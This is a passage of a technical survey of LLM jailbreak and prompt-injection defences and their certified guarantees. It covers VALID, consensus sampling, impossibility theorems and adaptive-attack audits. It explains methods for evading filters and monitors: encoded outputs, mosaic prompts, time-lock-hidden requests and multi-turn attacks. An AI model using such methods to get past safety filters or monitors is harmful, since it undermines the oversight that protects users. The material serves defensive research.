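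The tests on Vicuna covered the method and several other defenses, including SemanticSmooth, which rewrites copies of the prompt without disrupting them first. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines several readable jailbreak strategies. The adaptive version of PAIR attacked each defended model directly.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive PAIR | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
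| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify gives the best balance here, but most of its advantage over SmoothLLM seems to come from the rewriting, since SemanticSmooth does nearly as well. For both rewriting methods, the table shows the version where a small network picks the kind of rewriting for each prompt. Lin and colleagues trained that network on jailbreaks as well as harmless prompts. When the method picked at random, PAIR succeeded 36% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo 51%.

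Erase-and-check stopped the most PAIR attacks, although its certificate does not cover them. It also halved the share of harmless instructions that the model followed, so it may have stopped these attacks partly by rejecting many prompts of every kind.

### Rewritten requests and role-play

None of these certificates cover PAIR's prompts, because a rewritten request can differ from the original in every token. Allowing more changes does not solve this. Any prompt of 16 tokens can become any other with 16 replacements, so a model certified against 16 replacements would have to refuse every prompt of that length, including harmless ones. In text, unlike in images, even one changed word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Bounds that hold for every possible prompt therefore need a different approach.

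Some role-play prompts contain the request word for word inside a story, and erase-and-check could in principle find it by checking every continuous stretch of the prompt. For a 16-token request in a 555-token story, the average length in Shen and colleagues' collection, that would take about 163,000 checks. A filter that checks so many fragments out of context would probably flag something in almost any long text. If the attacker rewords the request, no fragment matches it and the proof no longer applies. Later audits tested how well input-side defences hold up against such rewording.

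Even when the attacker makes only the permitted changes, a certificate is only as reliable as the filter or judge behind it. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of plain AdvBench requests, and erase-and-check guarantees nothing for those. DistilBERT's perfect score was measured on requests that closely resemble its training data. Robey and colleagues count 24 requests in AdvBench that ask for almost the same thing, instructions for building a bomb.

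SmoothLLM's vote depends on a judge's labels, so the judge's mistakes affect what users receive. When prompts were heavily altered, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and a phrase-matching judge counted that reply as a jailbreak. Missing a harmful answer is more dangerous, because the answer then counts as a vote for safety and SmoothLLM may return it as the safe answer. The judge for PAIR's prompts was Llama Guard, which misses many harmful completions.

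## Can harmful completions be bounded for every possible prompt?

When an attacker can rewrite the whole request, a certificate cannot rely on any part of the prompt staying the same. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) therefore give any given completion a maximum probability that holds for every prompt. They designed the method for assistants with a narrow subject, such as a health service's chatbot that should not help users commit tax fraud.

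### Atomic and domain certificates

Let $M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a system returns the completion $y$ when it receives the prompt $x$. An atomic certificate for $y$ is a number $\varepsilon_y$ such that

$$M(y\mid x)\le\varepsilon_y\quad\text{for every prompt }x$$

The attack set is everything that anyone could type. A domain certificate sets a single limit for a whole set $F$ of forbidden completions:

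$$M(y\mid x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every prompt }x\text{ and every }y\in F$$

"Forbidden" here means off-topic, which includes more than harmful texts. Emde and colleagues suggest leaving meaningless repetition out of the forbidden set, since nobody would want it, but a company might include love poems if requests for them used too much of its computing power.

### How VALID works

VALID, short for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal, combines a capable main model $L$ with a small guide model $G$. The guide learns only from text on the permitted subject, so it gives other text a very low probability. It never receives the user's prompt. For each request, VALID does the following:

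1. The main model writes a completion $y$ of $N$ tokens.
2. VALID computes $L(y\mid x)$, the main model's probability for that text, and $G(y)$, the guide's probability for the same text without the prompt.
3. It releases $y$ if $\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)}\le kN$, where the developer chooses $k$.
4. Otherwise it discards $y$ and tries again. After $T$ failed tries, it declines to answer.

The rule lets the main model's probability exceed the guide's by a factor of up to $2^k$ per token on average. The limit for the whole text has to grow with its length because the total gap between the models does. Suppose the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 on medical text and 0.01 on other text. The gap is 1 bit per token on medical text and 3.3 bits on other text, so $k=2$ allows the medical text and rejects the other text at any length.

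Emde and colleagues adapted a rule from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). It limits how much more likely a model can be to generate a text than a safe model trained without the copyrighted work. In that definition, which *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) restates, the safe model's probabilities also depend on the prompt, whereas VALID's certificate relies on a guide model that scores text without the prompt.

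The proof is short. If $y$ fails the test for a given prompt, VALID never releases it in answer to that prompt. If $y$ passes, then $L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$, and the left-hand side is the chance of drawing $y$ on any one try. There are at most $T$ tries, so

$$M(y\mid x)\le 2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y)$$

The right-hand side of the bound does not depend on the prompt, so an attacker can't change it. An attacker normally looks for the prompt that makes a harmful text as likely as possible, but VALID rejects the text if the prompt makes it too likely, so the attacker can only raise its probability up to the limit. For instance, asking the model to repeat a sentence makes that sentence almost certain under $L$ but doesn't change its probability under $G$, so VALID rejects it.

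How low the limit is depends on the guide. For a completion of 50 tokens, with $k=3$ and $T=1$, the bound is $(8g)^{50}$, where $g$ is the guide's average probability per token (the geometric mean):

| Guide's probability per token | Bound on the completion |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | $2^{-182}$, about $10^{-55}$ |
| 0.05 | $2^{-66}$, about $10^{-20}$ |
| 0.1 | $2^{-16}$, about $10^{-5}$ |
| 0.2 | $2^{34}$, which is no limit at all |

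The bound becomes useless once the guide's probability per token reaches $2^{-k}$, which is one in eight here. Longer completions tighten the bound when the probability is below this threshold and loosen it when the probability is above.

### How tight the certificates are

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, they used Llama 3 8B as the main model. They trained the guide, which had 184 million parameters, from scratch on about 200,000 medical questions and answers, and then on the main model's answers. The off-topic texts were answers to general-knowledge questions, such as questions about geography.

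In all three tests, with $k$ set so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts had an atomic certificate below $10^{-10}$. In the medical test, the median certificate was about $10^{24}$ times lower than the probability that the unprotected model would produce the same text from an ordinary prompt.

A domain certificate requires rejecting more on-topic answers because it depends on the worst text in the set. In the medical test, a certificate of $10^{-5}$ made VALID reject 15% of them. Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. They counted a question as correct only if the main model answered it correctly and VALID would release the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at $10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $10^{-10}$.

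These domain certificates cover only the off-topic texts in the test data, since nobody can list all of $F$. Atomic certificates avoid this limitation because anyone with the guide can compute one for any text. However, the off-topic texts were mostly film reviews, quiz answers and the like, so the results show how tight the bounds are on ordinary text but are weak evidence about harmful completions.

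### Why a limit on each completion does not limit the total

VALID limits the probability of each harmful completion but not the sum of these probabilities, which Kapoor and colleagues call harmful reachability, $H$. If a harmful answer has $10^{12}$ rephrasings and each has a certified upper bound of $10^{-10}$, the bounds add up to 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

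Emde and colleagues acknowledge that summing the probabilities of all forbidden completions is intractable, so they certify a bound on the probability of the most likely one instead. But they overlook this difference in their example of how to choose $\varepsilon$. They write that a company that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year should aim for about $10^{-9}$. That is right if only one text is forbidden, but with 1,000 such texts at $10^{-9}$ each, the certificate would allow about 315 forbidden responses a year.

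Adding up VALID's bound over all harmful completions of 50 tokens gives, for $k=3$ and $T=1$,

$$H(x,g)\le 2^{150}\cdot G(\text{harmful})$$

where $G(\text{harmful})$ is the guide's total probability of writing any of them. This would be the strongest guarantee. To bring $H$ below 0.1%, however, the guide's total would have to be below about $7\times10^{-49}$. Checking this by sampling, with the interval that Nazeri and colleagues use, would take more than $10^{48}$ clean completions.

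A system can even satisfy every atomic certificate while all its answers are harmful. Suppose a prompt makes the main model write a 50-token text, choosing each token from 16 equally likely options, and every combination is harmful. Suppose also that the guide gives each of those options a probability of 0.01. The main model's probability per token is 1/16, or 6.25 times the guide's. With $k=3$, VALID allows a factor of 8, so it releases every one of these completions. Each has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, below its certified bound of $10^{-55}$, but their probabilities add up to 1.

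A real guide model would probably assign the key terms of a forbidden subject probabilities much lower than 0.01, so this attack may be hard to carry out. But an attacker who knows about VALID has a reason to ask for unpredictable wording, and the certificate does not guarantee that this will fail.

### Context and meaning

The guide does not receive the prompt, so it cannot be used to check whether an answer fits the question. In Emde and colleagues' example of a tax chatbot, the guide gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the user asks how often a tax report is due or how often to shower, though it is a good answer only to the first question. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

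The guide also models meaning poorly, so it may not distinguish a sentence from a similar one that says the opposite. A medical guide would probably assign dangerous medical advice about the same probability as good advice, since both use the same vocabulary. VALID's certificates are therefore weakest for harm within the permitted subject, and Emde and colleagues describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it.

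An attacker could also ask the main model to begin its answer with a string that raises the guide's probability for the whole text. The certificate still holds, but the bound is higher because the completion now includes the string. Emde and colleagues think this is unlikely to get a useful answer about bombs, for example, past a guide that was trained on no text about them.

### A pretrained guide

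Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, try to improve how well the guide captures meaning. They argue that a guide trained from scratch generalises poorly when a company has little text on its subject. Their method, PRISM, instead fine-tunes a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers on other subjects.

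The extra training is necessary because a pretrained model finds text on almost any subject fairly likely. Zhang and colleagues compared four training losses. One of the two best, gradient ascent, minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{medical}}[\log G(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}[\log G(y)]$$

so that medical answers become more likely and other answers less likely. The other turns the guide into a classifier that gives each answer a single score. Both rejected off-topic answers better than VALID and gave tighter bounds across eight test settings.

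Part of the gain may come from the off-topic training data, which VALID does not use. Pretraining also has a drawback, because it exposes PRISM's guide to many forbidden subjects that the guide must then be trained to give a low probability. VALID's guide is never trained on those subjects. An attacker could look for a subject missing from PRISM's 20,000 off-topic examples.

VALID's proof doesn't require $G$ to be a probability, so the bound on each completion still holds if $G$ is a suitably scaled positive score from a classifier. But while a guide's probabilities add up to at most 1 over all texts, a classifier's scores can add up to anything, so their sum cannot provide a limit on $H$, however good the classifier is.

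### Bounding the total with several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) bounds the total probability of harmful completions relative to that of other models. Its algorithm takes $m$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random and samples a completion $y$. It accepts $y$ with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give $y$, divided by the average of all $m$ probabilities. After $R$ rounds without an acceptance, it gives no answer.

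The chance of releasing $y$ in one round is then exactly the average of its $s$ lowest probabilities. This is at most the average probability of $y$ under the $s$ safest models. Adding up over all harmful completions gives

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in\text{safest }s}H_i(x,g)$$

where $H_i$ is the harmful reachability of model $i$. If the safest three of five models each have $H=10^{-6}$ on a prompt, ten rounds give at most $10^{-5}$, however the other two behave. The developer doesn't need a definition of harm, because the bound holds for any set of completions.

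However, the right-hand side of the bound depends on the prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that the same jailbreaks often work on different current models, and if all five models have $H=0.9$ on a prompt, the bound is useless. They expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a minority of the models. Even safe models often give the same text very different probabilities, and the algorithm then rarely answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the algorithm to exclude models it identifies as unsafe for a task, but this would help little against a jailbreak that works on most of them.

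### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

Several theorems set limits on what any defence can guarantee. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, conclude that if training leaves an undesired behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can bring it out. They describe the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

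$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ can be tiny. The theorem assumes that $P_-$ behaves badly after every prompt, with an average score of at most $\gamma<0$ on a scale from −1 to 1. It also assumes that the two parts are distinguishable: each further sentence of text from $P_-$ must favour $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. A prompt of

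$$\frac1\beta\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\Big)$$

sentences then exists that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$.

The proof treats the model as updating the odds of which part is producing the text. The attacker's prompt consists of sentences from $P_-$, and each one multiplies the odds of $P_-$ by roughly $e^\beta$ or more. The odds start near $\alpha$ and grow exponentially with the number of sentences, so the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is one in 66 million, $\beta=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, between four and five sentences are enough.

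Those values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. They could not extract the real $P_-$, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used its text as the prompt. Llama 2 13B's behaviour changed after about three sentences of this text, as their estimates predicted. They tested personality traits and political opinions, not help with weapons.

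The theorem also covers some common defences. Picking the best of $n$ answers increases the prompt length an attacker needs by only $\log(n)/\beta$ sentences, or about 1.4 for $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=5$. Putting a protective text before the user's message increases it in proportion to the text's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals strengthen $P_+$, so the attacker has to write more in total.

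There is evidence that harmful behaviour keeps a non-zero probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always picked the most likely token. With 10,000 samples per request and no jailbreak, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. The judge's errors matter a great deal at this scale, because a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would report a harmful answer for 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

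The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of harmful output. If a model writes a harmful sentence once in a million sentences, at random and regardless of the prompt, no prompt can make this behaviour more likely, and no part of the model meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also does not rule out limiting harmful outputs by capping prompt length, using training that removes the behaviour completely, or intervening while the model is running. Whether real models are mixtures of the kind the theorem assumes is an open question, although role-play jailbreaks fit that description.

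### Filters and encoded answers

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge the meaning of a text. Its simplest result applies to programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, so no filter can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless.

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out only a filter that never makes mistakes. A filter that rejects all code, for example, would block every harmful program but also every harmless one.

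Their main theorem accounts for limits on text length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that an encoded harmful text is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it. Suppose a filter permits text $z$ and forbids text $y$. Some encoding turns $y$ into $z$, so a user who knows that encoding may be reading $y$ when the model outputs $z$. The filter would then have to forbid $z$ as well. So a filter that sees only the output and has to be correct for every user must permit everything or nothing.

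In practice, attackers do not know the model's answer in advance, so they cannot choose an encoding that turns it into a particular harmless sentence. They can ask for ordinary encryption, but encrypted text looks random, and a filter can reject all random-looking text. A filter that also reads the prompt may find the encoding instructions. Glukhov and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to such filters, though judging programs remains a problem.

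### Harm assembled from harmless answers

An attacker can also split a forbidden task into harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, and someone who knows how they fit together could ask for each in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues call these requests mosaic prompts. A filter that judges one answer at a time cannot stop them, because each answer is harmless on its own.

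In the extreme case, a system may have only two possible answers. A user who can get the model to follow conditional instructions could assign 0 to one answer and 1 to the other, then ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, extracting a 50-token completion would take about 750 questions.

Mosaic prompts work only if the attacker knows how to divide the task and combine the answers, which is probably the hard part of many dangerous projects. A system could prevent these attacks by accepting only approved questions and giving only approved answers, after someone has checked the combinations, but it would then amount to a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as a matter of computer security, using measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

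The follow-up *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that robustness to jailbreaks gives a false sense of safety for this reason. It proposes measuring how much a model's answers help an attacker work out forbidden information, and concludes that defending against this inevitably makes the model less useful to everyone else. Even the strongest guarantee only limits $H$ for single completions, so a model with $H=0$ on every prompt could still supply all the parts of the forbidden information.

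### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

Companies often use prompt filters that are much smaller than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The attack uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve.

A toy version of the puzzle uses the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77. The task is to square 2 ten times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by 77. Someone who knows only 77 has to do all ten squarings, but the attacker knows the primes and can use a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Dividing 1,024 by $(7-1)(11-1)=60$ leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is $2^4=16$. With very large primes and many more squarings, nobody knows how to skip the work without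 the primes.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model needs random bits to sample text, so the attacker can use these instead to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The target model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

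The theorem shows that *some* model defeats every fast filter, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in. Ball and colleagues built that model to decode hidden messages, and they concede that it may be contrived. An ordinary model would need decoding instructions, which the filter might detect. They argue that attacks in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone used them, and conclude more broadly that safety cannot come from filters outside the model.

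They also prove a limit on output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They construct a model whose harmful answers look exactly like harmless ones, along with a definition of harm that depends on the hidden content. The result matters only when harm is hard to recognise, since a filter can still catch an answer that openly explains how to make a weapon. The theorems also don't apply to filters that can use the model's internals, or to prompt filters with as much computing power as the model.

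### Why VALID does not contradict these results

Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns a model that answers directly. Their prompts make bad behaviour likely under $L$, but VALID then compares the output with a guide that the prompt cannot influence. VALID never reduces the probability of a behaviour to zero. Many wordings can express the same behaviour, so the behaviour could become likely even while the probability of each wording stays within its certified bound.

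VALID also does not need to judge meaning. It rejects text that is improbable under the guide, whether or not the text is harmful. It will usually reject encrypted answers, because random-looking tokens are improbable in medical writing. This strictness lets it avoid the choice between permitting everything and permitting nothing. The parts of a mosaic can still get through if each looks like a normal answer on the permitted subject, and so can a series of one-word answers that spell out a forbidden text.

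Ball and colleagues' hidden requests could also get past VALID's guide, because it is a small model that is not given the prompt. The certificate would still hold, because it limits the probability of each completion without detecting attacks. If the model's answers looked like ordinary medical text but had hidden content, VALID would release many of them.

### Could VALID protect a general assistant?

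The guide-based method probably cannot bound harmful completions for every possible prompt in its present form. The guide has to assign high probability to permitted text and low probability to forbidden text, which is easiest when the two have little in common. A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, medicine and computer security, and a guide trained on all of these would give many harmful completions a fairly high probability.

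General assistants also have to use information from the prompt, and VALID penalises this. Suppose a user asks for a translation of a letter. The main model may give each token of the correct translation a probability of 0.8, while the guide, which hasn't seen the letter, gives it 0.01. VALID can release the translation only if $k$ is at least 6.3. For a harmful completion of 50 tokens, each also given 0.01 by the guide, raising $k$ from 3 to 6.3 weakens the bound from about $10^{-55}$ to about $10^{-5}$. If the guide gives each token 0.02 instead, the bound at $k = 6.3$ exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability of the harmful completion.

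A company could instead train a separate guide for each subject and let the system choose one for each prompt. Because an attacker could influence this choice, the certificate for a completion would have to use the highest probability that any guide gives it. The certificate would still hold for every prompt, but adding subjects could only weaken it. A guide for chemistry would also give its weakest protection against harmful chemistry.

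## Why do defences built for narrow threat models fail against other attacks?

A perplexity filter is a defence that takes little compute and stops one kind of jailbreak almost completely, but barely affects others. A language model scores how predictable each prompt is, and the system rejects prompts that are too unpredictable. When Zhou and colleagues tested such a filter on Vicuna, it cut the success rate of GCG's token strings from 58% to 1%. PAIR, which writes its jailbreaks in ordinary language, succeeded 82% of the time without the filter and 81% with it. The hand-written role-play template succeeded 79% of the time either way.

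The score for a prompt of $n$ tokens is its perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $P$ is the scoring model's probability for each token. A perplexity of 1,000 means that the tokens are as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 1,000 equally likely options. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG's strings scored above that level.

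A perplexity filter relies on attacks being improbable text. GCG's attacks are, because its search selects strings that work, regardless of how they read. But PAIR uses a language model to write its prompts, and the model chooses likely tokens. A threshold strict enough to stop those prompts would also stop many ordinary ones.

Even token strings can partly evade the filter. When Zhou and colleagues modified GCG to also keep the perplexity of its strings low, its success rate on Vicuna with the filter rose from 1% to 14%. This is still far below 58%, so the filter remains useful against token strings. In their tests on GPT-3.5, the filter also cut PAIR's success rate from 76% to 15%. This result doesn't fit the account given here, and nothing about the method explains why it should work on GPT-3.5 and not on Vicuna.

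### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, published attacks on 12 defences. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Only two of the defences, RPO and circuit breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks, while the other ten mainly target prompt injection.

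The attacks belong to four families, which all repeat the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, keeping the best and updating the search:

- **Gradient search.** This was GCG with white-box access, and the team used it only on RPO.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model without safety training had 32 sessions per request, with five tries in each, and training updated its weights between sessions.
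- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, on prompt injection only.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the target model for the protective prompts and filters tested on prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
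|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Optimised suffix | Gradient; reinforcement learning | 96%; 98% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Evolutionary | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Evolutionary | 95% |
| Circuit breakers | Training on harmful completions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
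| MetaSecAlign | Training on injections | Evolutionary | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Evolutionary | 90%, 94%, 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that the model can still repeat a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the actions | Evolutionary | 95% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task. The figure for MELON comes from Llama 3.3 70B with an attacker who knew the defence. The attack on MELON still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know the defence, so keeping the method secret would not have prevented it.

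At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people because it pools the successes of many participants but counts only a single run of the search. Of the participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

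Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors are an unlikely explanation. But they tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them, and they give no success rate for the undefended model with the RPO and circuit breaker results. The base model also affects success rates. Against GPT-5 Mini, the evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and 47% of the time with Spotlighting.

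### Attacks missing from the attack set

Some defences fail even when the attacker does not adapt to them. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks in fluent language from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models behind five defences that screen or alter the prompt. Before looking at the data, they stated the assumption each defence depends on and predicted what the results would look like if the jailbreaks violated it.

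SmoothLLM relies on a few changed characters to break the attack, but typing errors don't change what a role-play story means. Erase-and-check relies on deleting the end of the prompt to expose a plain harmful request. If the whole prompt carries the request, deleting more of it should make no difference, and the average attack success rate was 13.2% whether the method erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records at any of five thresholds.

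Four of the six models refused every jailbreak without a defence, so most of the successes came from the other two:

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

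Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in. Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt while keeping its meaning. Both can reproduce a fluent jailbreak, because the jailbreak works through its meaning.

Pratap and colleagues found that 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence had a higher ASR than the undefended model, and they conclude that defences can make models less safe. SmoothLLM could do this, since it garbles prompts and that may weaken a model's refusals. But five of the 11 cases involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which only block prompts and so cannot make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The increases in those five cases, which reach 11 points on DeepSeek-R1, must come from random variation, judge errors or the way the test was run. SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4 is not much larger, so it may have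 the same causes. The audit is good evidence that the defences don't help against these jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

Conversations are another common omission. In the same audit, attacks that spread a request over four turns succeeded in 42% of 6,000 conversations. DeepSeek-R1 had refused all 100 single prompts, but the attacks succeeded in 76% of its conversations. A monitor was supposed to stop them. It gives turn $i$ a harm score $\ell_i$, keeps a running total

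$$G_i=\max(0,\;G_{i-1}+\ell_i)$$

and raises an alarm when $G_i$ passes a threshold. This rule detects attacks quickly if their turns have positive scores on average. When each turn looks harmless, the total stays near zero. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the successful attacks and in 15% of the other conversations, so an alarm carried almost no information. The original monitor reported a 93% success rate on its own benchmark, but its developers had not specified how to add up the scores. The auditors chose this rule themselves, and part of the failure may be due to their version.

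The largest comparison of single prompts with conversations comes from Cisco, which sells security products for AI. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in conversations. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations. The ranking of the models changed as well:

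| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts, so more turns do not always help the attacker. However, the two tests seem to have used different requests, which could explain part of the gap in either direction. Cisco also chose prompts that tend to work and ran only about 97 conversations per model. Its error margins are probably too narrow, because they treat attacks within the same conversation as independent. Still, a gap as large as Gemini's is hard to attribute to these problems alone, and a developer who tested only single prompts would have missed it.

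### A weak search makes a model look robust

A defence can also fail against attacks that its attack set does include, because the original test never found them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe attacks and certificates as bounds on the same unknown quantity. In terms of harmful reachability,

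$$\max_{x\ \text{tried}}H_\theta(x,g)\;\le\;\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}(g)}H_\theta(x,g)\;\le\;\text{certified limit}$$

Where no useful certificate exists, as for most jailbreaks, only the left-hand side is available, and a poor search makes it too low.

Image recognition researchers can check their test of a defence by running an attack with no limit on how much it changes the picture. Such an attack can replace the whole picture, so if it fails, the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because even unlimited automated attacks often fail there without a lot of manual work.

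A stronger attack can show how much an earlier test missed. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, train an attacker model on its own more and less successful attempts, using only the target's text output. The revised paper, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), compares this method, IHO, with earlier attacks on Llama 3 8B. Each attack could sample 512 completions per request and needed only one success.

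| Version of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best other earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 33% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 32% | 62% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 15% | 42% | 57% |

Circuit breakers lower the success rate of GCG by 53 points but that of IHO by only 11. IHO was trained on these 60 requests, but its success rate against circuit breakers was even higher, at 72%, on 40 others.

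RPO's training had the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues broke RPO with GCG, the kind of attack it was trained against, so its failure cannot be due to training that left out this kind of attack.

### Optimising something other than harm

Even a thorough search can optimise the wrong quantity. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they measure how closely an input resembles those attacks. Many successful injections looked harmless out of context. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also rejected many more ordinary inputs.

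RPO and R2D2 have a similar flaw, since their training losses use fixed target texts. Attackers make the corresponding mistake when they optimise for a response that opens by agreeing to the request. This made one defence look far stronger than it was, until Geisler and colleagues optimised for a judge's score instead.

A judge's score is also only a proxy for harm, and an attacker trained on it learns to exploit the judge's errors. One of the IHO researchers labelled completions by hand, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them, and found that the automated success rates were up to 213% higher than the corrected rates. The correction was larger for circuit breakers than for less robust models, so the 62% in the table overstates how often the attack obtained a harmful answer.

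Even the corrected rates may be too high. If the judge flags $K$ completions for a request and a share $p$ of its flags are correct, the researchers count the request as broken with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p=0.3$ and $K=10$, that is 97%. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that misclassifies one answer to a request will probably misclassify similar answers.

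Nasr and colleagues had the same problem when they attacked StruQ. Their attacker earned high scores by repeating a phrase, so the scores did not measure how well the defence worked. A surrogate can therefore make a defence look weaker than it is when the attacker optimises it, or stronger when the defender does.

### Conditions that change after testing

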